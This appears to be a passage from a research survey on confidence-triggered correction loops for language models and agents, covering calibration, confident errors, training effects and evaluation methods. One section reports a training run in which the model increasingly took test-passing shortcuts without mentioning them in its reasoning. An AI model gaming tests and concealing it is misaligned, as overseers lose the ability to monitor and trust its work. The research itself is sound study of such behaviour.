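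Better-placed questions didn't clearly help agents finish their tasks. On the altered ALFWorld tasks, average success was 37% with the separate score and 41% with the single one. On WebShop, it was 10% and 8%. Across all five sets of tasks in the study, including three without missing details, it was 27.0% with the separate score and 27.8% with the single one. Matsnev attributes this drop to the extra reasoning about the request, which left less for the task itself, but a difference this small could also be due to chance.

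The best threshold varied widely, as these F1 scores show.

| Model and task | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ALFWorld | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, WebShop | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1, ALFWorld | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 gave DeepSeek its best result on ALFWorld and its worst on WebShop. With the same change, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions on ALFWorld and detected only 3.7% of the incomplete requests there.

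### Learning when to step in

An agent may also need help before the step where it seems most uncertain. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by inserting a message into the agent's prompt. The message could contain the agent's own reflection, a critic's review, the next action from a stronger model, or advice based on the agent's common failures.

For each of 1,864 runs, the researchers tried each kind of message at every step except the last, then let the agent finish from there. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The agents used Gemma-4-31B or Qwen3.6-35B, and the tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps.

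On AppWorld, 14 uncertainty scores together identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the scores that were best at identifying failing runs were not the best at identifying the steps where help would work. P(True) was among the weakest at detecting failure with Gemma, yet it was the most consistent at identifying those steps. Even so, when the help was advice based on common failures, the median rank correlation between P(True) and the advice's benefit across the steps of a run was only 0.15.

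Finding the agent's mistake didn't show when to intervene either. In runs that could still be rescued, the first mistake a judge identified usually came in the last third, but intervening was most useful in the middle. The four kinds of message also worked best at different steps, so no single moment was best for all of them.

The researchers' own method, VoS, learns from the alternative endings to predict how much the advice would change the final result, using all 14 scores and the step number. It steers only if the prediction passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that VoS would steer no more than a chosen share of successful training runs, between 5% and 30%. They limit this share because steering can't improve a run that would have succeeded anyway, and can make it worse. Steering successful AppWorld runs at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.14 with Gemma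 and 0.32 with Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

VoS can work during a run, or it can start after the run ends, going back to an earlier step and continuing from there. The table gives success rates for AppWorld and ALFWorld, and scores out of 100 for WebShop.

| Task and agent | Without steering | VoS during the run | VoS after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
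| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

The average gain was 7.8 points, but almost half of the total gain came from Qwen on ALFWorld. The other ten results averaged 4.9 points. Steering every Qwen run once on ALFWorld reached 69.0% success, so much of the gain there came from the advice rather than from choosing when to give it. But on AppWorld, steering every Qwen run lowered success by 9.9 points, while VoS raised it slightly.

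VoS beat the strongest of five earlier triggers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and its average lead across all 12 was 2.9 points. DIAL's trigger was one of the five, but it was tested without DIAL's simulations, which on AppWorld would have needed the hidden tests that decide whether the agent has succeeded.

Training the monitor to predict the measured effect of steering, rather than failure, raised Gemma's success on AppWorld after rollback from 69.3% to 73.4%. The lower figure was almost the same as without steering. This supports the earlier distinction between how likely an agent is to fail and how much an intervention would help.

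Rolling back a finished run is possible in a simulation, but a real agent can't always undo its actions. VoS also needs the model's token probabilities. A monitor that used only stated confidence achieved at most about a third of the gain on AppWorld, partly because Gemma stated complete certainty at 86% of its steps.

### Moving a trigger to another model or task

If a new model's scores are merely higher or lower overall, a developer can retune the threshold, but retuning doesn't fix a reversed correlation. If simulation helps most at low entropy, a rule that simulates above an entropy of 1 favors the wrong steps, and moving the threshold to 0.5 or 2 doesn't change that. The developer would have to make the rule simulate below the threshold instead, or use different features.

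The relationship between uncertainty and the benefit of help can also change direction with the kind of help. For Gemma on AppWorld, higher token entropy was associated with more benefit from one kind of help and less from another. The two kinds were advice based on common failures and an action from a stronger model. A trigger tuned for one may therefore be wrong for the other, even with the same model and task.

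None of these experiments took a trigger fitted to one model and used it unchanged on another. Reversing all of DIAL's weights is an extreme test, and a transferred trigger might keep some useful features, so the loss of 23 to 37 points is not an estimate of the loss from a typical transfer. Repeating the paired trials for each combination of model, task and intervention is safer than transferring a trigger. DIAL needed 50 practice tasks per combination, far less than the full set of alternative endings used for VoS, but it also needed an environment that the software could copy and restart.

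## Confident errors and the effects of training

A trigger that fires only at low confidence misses confident errors even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.95, 50 of them are wrong, and a system that searches only below 0.90 returns all 50 unchecked.

The number of confident errors depends on the threshold as well as the model. When Asaria and colleagues taught models to abstain without using labels, the models still answered 36% of all questions wrongly and too confidently for the signal to flag. The signal was informative, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. The 36% must also come from a fairly lenient threshold, because at the stricter settings described earlier, the models gave wrong answers to only about 2% to 7% of all questions.

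### Where confident errors come from

Pretraining penalizes a model for failing to predict its training text, whether or not the text is true. If nine in ten passages on some question repeat a misconception, the model minimizes its penalty by giving the misconception a probability of about 90%. This probability reflects how often people repeat the claim, so it can be high even when the claim is false. Sampling repeatedly or having the model check its answer from memory may not catch the error, because both draw on the same training text.

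A model can also pick a wrong answer because it is closely associated with the question. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, give examples such as Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* and Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, which John le Carré wrote. Del Toro is a film director, and Fleming wrote spy novels.

Huang's team also measured how close the models came to the right answer when making such errors. For each question, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by the probability the model gave it of starting the answer. On TriviaQA, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects, the median rank was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen. Choosing a different token from the model's top few candidates could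 therefore fix some errors about well-known subjects, but few about obscure ones.

Stronger models may have the right answer stored and still fail to give it. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third of them without extra reasoning. Extra reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts they couldn't recall directly. A loop that starts extra reasoning only when confidence is low would miss the chance to recover a fact whenever the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

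### Errors that rewording can correct

Some wrong answers depend on how the user phrases the question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each question in up to 30 other ways, varied the instructions and sampling settings, and gave no hints. They then sorted the wrong answers into three groups:

- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one of these changes corrects.
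- A confabulation is an error that none of them corrects, with the model never expressing doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty means that no version gets the right answer, but at least one gets a reply such as "I don't know".

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the story is about Noah.

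| Instructions | Semantic illusions | Confabulations | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One version also invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

When a single instruction invited the model to admit doubt, it expressed uncertainty in most of the cases where it had confabulated before. Many of these errors were therefore not firm beliefs. The 36% in the table is a share of wrong answers and is unrelated to the 36% in the abstention study, which is a share of all questions.

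Kim's team counts an answer as confident if its wording contains no doubt, even if its token probabilities are low, so a loop can still catch some of these errors. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 34% of the confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions. They missed 50% of the few confabulations that remained when the model could admit doubt. The 50% average is uncertain because the detectors' miss rates varied widely. Miss rates also don't measure how many correct answers the detectors flagged by mistake.

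The two kinds of error need different interventions. The seven methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2–4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations, so a search is more promising for these errors.

A loop can't easily identify the kind of error, because doing so requires the correct answer. Asking the question in several ways and taking the most common answer may not help either. For the median semantic illusion, only 17% of Gemma's answers and 13% of Llama's answers to the reworded questions were correct, so the correct answer would win a vote only if the wrong answers were widely split.

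Some semantic illusions may also be lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right each time, and its guesses are independent, it has a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. One right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the fact.

### More confidence after instruction tuning

Huang, Li and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with versions tuned to follow instructions, using 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counted 0.95 or more as high. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many high-confidence answers were wrong.

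| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 of 2,475 (4%) | 1,366 of 5,499 (25%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 of 1,935 (3%) | 1,768 of 6,908 (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 of 1,444 (3%) | 596 of 5,592 (11%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 of 1,746 (3%) | 560 of 5,326 (11%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 of 2,831 (4%) | 2,061 of 8,788 (23%) |

In a calibrated model, at most 5% of these answers should be wrong. All five base models met that standard, and none of the tuned models did.

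Raising the threshold helped only moderately. When the researchers dropped the least confident 30% of the high-confidence answers from two tuned models, accuracy on the rest rose from 74.6% to 79.1% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 82.0% for Qwen3-8B. Out of every 100 high-confidence answers, this removed 11 wrong and 19 right ones for Mistral, and 14 wrong and 16 right ones for Qwen. Dropping 30 at random would have removed about 8 wrong ones.

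The researchers argue that instruction tuning makes models more certain of right and wrong answers alike, until confidence can't separate them. The counts partly support this. High-confidence right answers rose to between 1.7 and 3.6 times their earlier number, while confident errors rose to between 10 and 35 times theirs.

Sharpening alone wouldn't make the errors harder to find, because a higher threshold would work just as well if the order of the scores stayed the same. But tuning seems to have worsened the order too. The base version of Mistral-7B was wrong on 4% of its most confident answers, which covered 11% of the questions. The tuned version was wrong on 21% of its most confident answers, which covered 17% of the questions. The difference in coverage is probably too small to explain the gap in error rates.

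The prompt format also contributes to the high confidence. In a separate test, the researchers gave tuned models questions either with or without the usual chat format.

| Model | Confident errors, base version | Tuned version, plain question | Tuned version, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that most of the increase comes from changes to the model's weights. But with a plain question, only 51% of the increase remained for Mistral, 15% for Llama and 34% for Qwen. The chat format therefore seems to account for most of the increase in two of the three models. The comparison is imperfect because the base models' prompts also contained worked examples. The result fits Kim and Kang's finding that the text before an answer can greatly change its token probabilities.

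The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the published tables disagree. In the main results, tuning lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%. In a breakdown of the same questions, tuning raised the model's accuracy from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The tuned Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another. Confident errors increase greatly after tuning in every version of the results, but by different factors.

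### How preference training rewards confidence

The researchers also followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through the stages of Tülu 3, a training process whose intermediate models are public. The percentages in the two middle columns are shares of all questions.

| After this stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
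| Imitating example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred over the other. Training compares how much the model has raised the probability of each answer since the start of this stage. If *m* is the scaled difference in favor of the preferred answer, the penalty is

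ln(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ).

The penalty is 0.31 when the difference *m* is 1, 0.05 when it is 3 and 0.007 when it is 5. It keeps falling however large *m* becomes, so training always rewards the model for favoring the preferred answer more strongly, whether or not that answer is true.

The last stage rewarded only right answers, yet confident errors increased again. This may be because a model that usually gets a question right gets more reward by giving its most likely answer every time. If it does the same on questions it gets wrong, it will become more certain of those answers too.

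Huang's team tried to limit this by capping *m*, with a lower cap for questions the starting model was uncertain about. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35%. The model had made 1,615 before this training, so the cap mainly prevented new confident errors and removed few existing ones. After one pass, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4%.

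### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A reward can instead encourage a model to state its real chance of being right. Let *p* be the stated confidence, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score gives a penalty of

(*p* − *y*)².

This is a proper scoring rule, which means the model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The table compares it with two rewards that look similar, for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

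| Reward | Expected reward at 50% confidence | At 70% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier: −(*p* − *y*)² | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| +*p* if right, −*p* if wrong | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| *p*, whether right or wrong | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Only the Brier score is highest at 70%. The reward in the second row punishes confident errors, but it still favors complete certainty whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The reward in the last row favors certainty in every case.

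If the Brier score is the only reward, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21. Adding 1 point for a right answer removes this incentive, because the honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0 for the deliberate mistake.

Guo, Gu and colleagues used this same combination as the reward in the retrieval experiment described earlier. After that training, few wrong answers had a stated confidence above 0.5, although a model that lowered its confidence on every answer could achieve the same result. Uncertainty-aware fine-tuning, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, also uses known answers. It changes the training penalty to favor lower certainty when the model is wrong.

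Even an ideal reward can't teach a model to state lower confidence in its wrong answers if it can't distinguish them from its right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that all seem equally familiar to it, and 20 of the answers repeat misconceptions. Its best strategy is to state 80% confidence every time, so a trigger that fires below 70% misses all 20 errors. Mistakes in the answers used for training would also teach the model to be confident in those mistakes.

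### Rewarding confidence itself

Developers don't always have correct answers to train on. Zhang and colleagues describe a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need them, because it rewards a model according to its own uncertainty. In one simple version, the model would answer each question several times and earn a reward for each answer that matched the most common one.

Training a model to favor its own most common answers can improve accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to detect. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. It answers 70 of them correctly 80% of the time and the other 30 correctly 30% of the time, so its average accuracy is 65%. If training worked perfectly, the model would always give its most common answer to each question, and accuracy would rise to 70%, the same as with a majority vote over many samples. But it would now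 give the same wrong answer every time on the other 30 questions, so disagreement between samples could no longer reveal those errors.

DPO doesn't reward confidence directly, because people or another model choose the preferred answers. But it has a similar trade-off. In the Tülu 3 model, preference training raised the share of questions with confident right answers by 8 percentage points and the share with confident wrong answers by 1.6. A user who wants a single answer might welcome that change, but a loop that uses the same confidence threshold to catch errors would miss more of them.

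### When training changes what a model admits

A penalty on what a model writes can hide a problem without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

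Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details about the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often the model used words related to shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

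If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The model's vocabulary therefore changed much more than the number of shortcuts it openly mentioned.

A penalty for expressing doubt could have a similar effect, because stated confidence is also text that a model writes about its own work. The model might learn to leave out the doubt and still give the same wrong answers. A proper scoring rule is less open to this problem because it compares the stated confidence with whether the answer is correct, so hiding doubt about a wrong answer lowers the score. The comparison with the incident is limited, since mentioning a shortcut differs from giving a confidence score for a factual answer. The incident also provides no evidence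 that training would distort token probabilities or probes in the same way.

### What internal signals still detect

A model's activations can contain signs of an error even when it gives the answer a very high probability. Huang, Li and colleagues found that, among answers with confidence of at least 0.95, agreement between ten samples was barely better than chance at identifying errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the tuned Mistral-7B and 0.52 for the Qwen model. The entropy of the final layer's prediction did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

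Probes trained on 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers, all with high confidence, did better still. For a Mistral model after ten passes of DPO, they had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 in the middle and late layers. This conflicts with the paper's claim that confident errors give no early warning inside the model. The researchers based that claim on how late the model settles on its first token, which is similar for right and wrong answers, but the probes could use other information in the activations.

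An AUROC of 0.80 would make a probe useful but not decisive. Suppose the probe's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and 25 of every 100 confident answers are wrong. A threshold that flagged 20% of the right answers would then catch 64% of the errors. Withholding every flagged answer would remove 16 wrong answers and 15 right ones, and about 13% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

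If the system could lose no more than 3% of the right answers, the same probe would catch about 24% of the errors. That would still be better than the methods Huang's team tested on Llama 3 8B that don't retrain the model. The ones that kept at least 97% of the right answers removed between 4.8% and 8.3% of the confident errors. The best of these, DoLa, changes the model's prediction by contrasting its layers.

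Kim's team also found that internal signals were better at detecting confabulations than signals based on wording or agreement between samples. Stated doubt was the weakest signal for these errors, as expected when the answer expresses no doubt. But the comparison covers only two models and a few methods of each kind.

Here too, probes can rely on anything correlated with errors. Confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* were most common for less popular subjects, so a probe could score well by detecting obscurity. It would then flag right answers about little-known people and miss popular misconceptions. Huang's team trained and tested the probes on answers from the same collection of questions, so their results don't rule this out. If a model learned a falsehood from its training text the same way it learned true facts, its activations may contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

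## How to test whether a loop reduces errors

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a loop works, and neither does a better confidence signal. A loop can raise accuracy even if its confidence signal is worthless, because an intervention that fixes more answers than it breaks helps even when applied at random. In the retrieval tests by Sah and colleagues, retrieving at random produced about 70% of the F1 gain that came from retrieving when confidence was low.

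A loop with a good signal can still be harmful, because AUROC doesn't measure how the intervention changes the answers. In *The Intervention Paradox*, described earlier, acting on an accurate critic's predictions lowered one agent's success rate.

### The procedure

A test needs questions with known answers, and a threshold that the developers chose on other questions.

1. Run the model on every question with and without the loop, starting from the same first answer.
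2. Count the fixes and breaks. Sort the remaining errors into those the trigger never flagged, those it flagged but the intervention didn't fix, and those the intervention created.
3. Compare the loop with a trigger that fires equally often but at random.
4. Compare it with an oracle, which intervenes only where that helps.
5. Count all tokens and calls, including those that produce the confidence signal.
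6. Count the wrong answers that reach the user without a warning.
7. Repeat the test on harder and unfamiliar questions without changing the threshold.

Running the intervention once on every question, flagged or not, provides the data for both comparisons. The paired trials for DIAL used the same idea on a random half of an agent's steps.

### A worked example

In this invented test, a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The loop runs on 300 of the questions, 180 of which the model got wrong. It fixes 72 of the wrong answers (40%) and breaks 12 of the 120 right ones (10%). The other rows assume the same fix and break rates on all questions.

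| Policy | Interventions | Fixes | Breaks | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Random trigger | 300 | 36 | 21 | 715 |
| Always intervene | 1,000 | 120 | 70 | 750 |
| Confidence trigger | 300 | 72 | 12 | 760 |
| Oracle trigger | 120 | 120 | 0 | 820 |

The loop gains 60 right answers. A random trigger would have gained 15, so the signal accounts for the other 45. Always intervening does almost as well as the loop but takes more than three times as many interventions, so in practice the signal is useful here mostly because it saves computation.

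Of the 240 errors left, the trigger missed 120, and the intervention failed to fix 108 and created 12. A perfect trigger with the same intervention would give 820 right answers. A perfect intervention with the same trigger would fix all 180 flagged errors and give 880. The developers should therefore improve the intervention first.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test by replacing the result of every check with the right answer. They compared a trigger based on predicted failure with a rule that estimated the value of each action. On GSM8K with the original checks, the rule's average shortfall from the best available choice was 0.386, against 0.414 for the trigger. When checks always gave the right answer, the shortfalls were 0.018 and 0.144. The weakness of the original checks had apparently hidden most of the benefit of choosing actions better. On HotpotQA,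 though, the gap hardly changed.

### Errors that move and errors that remain

Before the loop, 120 of the 300 errors (40%) had confidence scores too high to set off the trigger. Afterwards, the same 120 errors made up 50% of the remaining 240. Their share rose only because the loop removed other errors.

A loop can turn errors that the confidence signal detects into errors that it misses. Developers can check for this by scoring the final answers with the original signal and threshold. Suppose retrieving passages for the flagged questions cuts total errors from 300 to 240, but the model now gives high confidence to 70 of the 120 wrong answers that remain among those questions. Confident errors then rise from 120 to 190, so a later check with the same threshold would miss 70 more errors than it would have without the loop. The number of confident errors is a better measure of this problem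 than their share of all errors, which can rise even when the loop only corrects flagged errors.

A test should also measure how many errors reach the user without a warning. If the system marks all 300 flagged answers as doubtful, 120 of the 700 unmarked answers are wrong. If it removes the marks after the intervention, all 240 errors reach the user without a warning. In the clinical test described earlier, Tahermazandarani and colleagues counted wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.8 as unsafe. That count depends on the cutoff, so the results should include the cutoff too.

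### What a second try does by itself

A random trigger tests the timing of an intervention but not its content. A second attempt may be more accurate because the question gets another try, or because a stronger model makes the attempt. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) separates these effects in systems where one model revises another's draft. With one pair of models, revision raised accuracy on GPQA from 61.6% to 79.3%. But the second model reached 76.3% without the draft, so the draft added at most three points. With another pair, the second model scored 87.4% with the draft and 89.9% without it.

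For agents, the equivalent control is to return to the same step and continue without any message. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li and colleagues subtracted the effect of this control from their results. When they applied their method, VoS, after the run on ALFWorld, the subtraction reduced Gemma's gain from 10.7 points to 5.0. About half of the gain had therefore come from running the agent again, even though they had set the temperature to zero, which should make runs repeatable. VoS still had the best result in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

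Computing the signal can also take more computation than the intervention. Computing P(True) for one of Gemma's steps on AppWorld required processing 7,559 extra tokens, slightly more than the step itself required. If the software kept the earlier context in memory, it had to process only 33 extra tokens. A test that counts only the tokens in the final answer would not show this difference.

### McNemar's test

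Even an intervention with no effect can produce more fixes than breaks by chance. McNemar's test asks how likely that is. It ignores the questions on which both runs were right or both were wrong, because these don't show which run was better. With *f* fixes and *b* breaks, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) computes

χ² = (|*f* − *b*| − 1)² / (*f* + *b*).

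If fixes and breaks were equally likely, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. In the worked example it is 59²/84, or 41.4, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. When Agrawal and colleagues' solver checked its own answers on JEEBench, it made 33 fixes and 50 breaks. That gives 3.1, which is below 3.84, so chance could explain the loss.

When a loop changes only a few answers, the probability of a given split between fixes and breaks can be calculated exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 questions, eight fixes and one break. If each of the nine changes were equally likely to be a fix or a break, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time (20 in 512). The same net gain of seven would be much weaker evidence if it came from 30 fixes and 23 breaks.

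Comparing the loop with the unaided model tests whether the whole system reduces errors. To test whether the confidence signal contributes, developers should use McNemar's test to compare the loop with a version triggered at random, preferably over several random draws.

Some fixes and breaks occur when the same test is simply run again. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest on 18 flawed items that the model Opus 5 should have rejected. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven items, with three fixes and four breaks.

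Scores from two runs under the same protocol can even differ by a statistically significant amount. In *ACED-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents gather and use causal evidence, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell between two such runs from 50% to 35% on one measure (*p* = 0.039) and from 43% to 22% on another (*p* = 0.003). Repeating the run without the loop several times shows how large a difference can arise without it.

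### Harder and unfamiliar questions

Retuning the threshold on each new set of questions hides the failure that users would experience. Suppose the loop in the worked example is run on 1,000 harder questions, of which the model answers 500 correctly. With the threshold unchanged, the trigger flags 200 wrong answers and 50 right ones, and the intervention now fixes 20% of the flagged wrong answers and breaks 10% of the flagged right ones. The loop gains 35 right answers instead of 60, and the number of unflagged errors rises from 120 to 300. Reporting the gain alone would omit the rise in unflagged errors and make the loop look only somewhat less useful.

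The result at the frozen threshold shows what the system would have done, while the risk-coverage curves described earlier show what other thresholds could have achieved.

### Testing an agent during its run

An agent can be overconfident at some times and underconfident at others. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues propose a protocol for detecting this. At several checkpoints in each run, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed. Their main measure, TC-ECE, is the calibration error of these forecasts, pooled over all checkpoints.

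Averaging over the whole run can hide large errors, so the protocol also reports the gap between stated and actual success at different stages. The table gives stated minus actual success in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Agent and task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
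| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents became more overconfident as their runs went on, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. For the first agent, recalibrating all forecasts together cut TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed its late overconfidence. A trigger that fires at low confidence would be least likely to fire on the longest runs.

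The protocol also compares each signal with a forecast based only on the step number. On ALFWorld, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama, while the step number had 0.76 and 0.77. Recalibration made Llama's forecasts almost perfectly calibrated by making them nearly identical, which left their AUROC at 0.50.

The baseline must not use the final length of the run, which a live monitor can't know. Length partly predicts the outcome: on HotpotQA, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Because checkpoints from one run share the same outcome, Lin and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling whole runs. They also refit any recalibration on each new sample, which roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the two fitted forecasts in their main comparison.

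Developers should switch off the loop while measuring the signal that controls it. Otherwise the loop will end or alter runs in which the signal was low, and the remaining checkpoints will be a biased sample. A separate test with the loop on can measure the effect of the interventions.

A test should measure the timing of warnings separately from their accuracy, because an accurate warning may be too late if it comes after the damage is visible. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in the action at that step. Many runs later got back to where they had been, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because undoing the damage used up the allowed steps.

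### An audit of confident errors

In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) audited confident errors directly, using 532 yes-or-no factual questions in 11 subject areas. GPT-4.1-mini answered them under three instructions: always answer, abstain if the question lacks detail, or look critically for problems before answering or abstaining. The first three columns of numbers are calculated from the published accuracy and coverage.

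| Instruction | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Withheld (%) | Confidently wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 63.9 | 36.1 | 0 | 21.1 |
| Cautious abstention | 31.8 | 10.9 | 57.3 | 2.8 |
| Self-critique with abstention | 38.5 | 18.6 | 42.9 | 6.4 |

Self-critique cut confident errors by more than two thirds, but much of that came from answering less. Withholding 42.9% of the original answers at random would have left about 36.5% right, 20.6% wrong and 12.0% confidently wrong. Self-critique left only two points more right answers than that. It reduced confident errors much more than random withholding would have, perhaps partly because the model stated lower confidence in answers that were still wrong. The cautious instruction left 4.5 points more right answers than random withholding would have.

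An average can also hide harm in particular subjects. Okutomi scored each answer by its squared error, with a fixed loss of 0.25 for abstaining. Self-critique reduced the average loss by 0.101 in medical epidemiology and 0.099 in social statistics, but increased it by 0.049 in literature and media and 0.064 in technical standards. The model's error rate in each subject predicted which subjects would benefit, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but the entropy of its stated confidence didn't. Choosing where to use self-critique therefore required labeled questions from each subject.

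Okutomi also tested whether a small disturbance would expose confident errors. Three open models processed the same questions with slight random changes to their input activations. Their internal states moved about as much for questions GPT-4.1-mini had answered confidently but wrongly as for those it had answered confidently and correctly. The test is indirect because the errors were GPT-4.1-mini's, not the open models' own, but its results don't support using such disturbances to detect confident errors.

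### Errors of unequal harm

Simply counting the errors a loop fixes and the errors it introduces gives a misspelled name the same weight as a dangerous dose. Developers can instead assign a weight to each kind of error, then compare the total weight of the errors the loop removes with the total weight of those it adds. They should set the weights before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose weights that favor the loop.

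In the worked example, suppose an ordinary error has a weight of 1 and a dangerous one a weight of 50. If all 72 fixes correct ordinary errors, they remove 72 units of harm. If two of the 12 breaks introduce dangerous errors, the breaks add 110 units, so the loop increases total harm despite producing 60 more right answers. If only one does, the breaks add 61 units and the loop reduces total harm.

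Rare harms are hard to rule out with an ordinary test set. If a loop flags 120 right answers and turns none of them into a dangerous one, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5% at the 95% confidence level. McNemar's test doesn't help, because it counts every change equally, however harmful. Repeatedly resampling the questions and recomputing the total harm gives a better idea of the uncertainty, but only if the test contains enough dangerous cases. Developers can add such cases and then weight them by how often they occur in real use.

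Okutomi's fixed loss for abstaining also implies a judgment about how harmful wrong answers are. A wrong answer stated with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.64, and a right one has a loss of 0.04. At that confidence, abstaining gives a lower average loss only if fewer than 65% of the answers are right. That threshold may be sensible for trivia but far too lenient for medical advice.

### Whether users trust the remaining answers more

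A loop that reduces errors can still lead people to act on more of them if it makes them trust the answers more. Suppose that without the loop, users accept half of the 300 wrong answers and so act on 150. If the loop cuts the wrong answers to 240 but users accept more than 62.5% of them, they act on more than 150.

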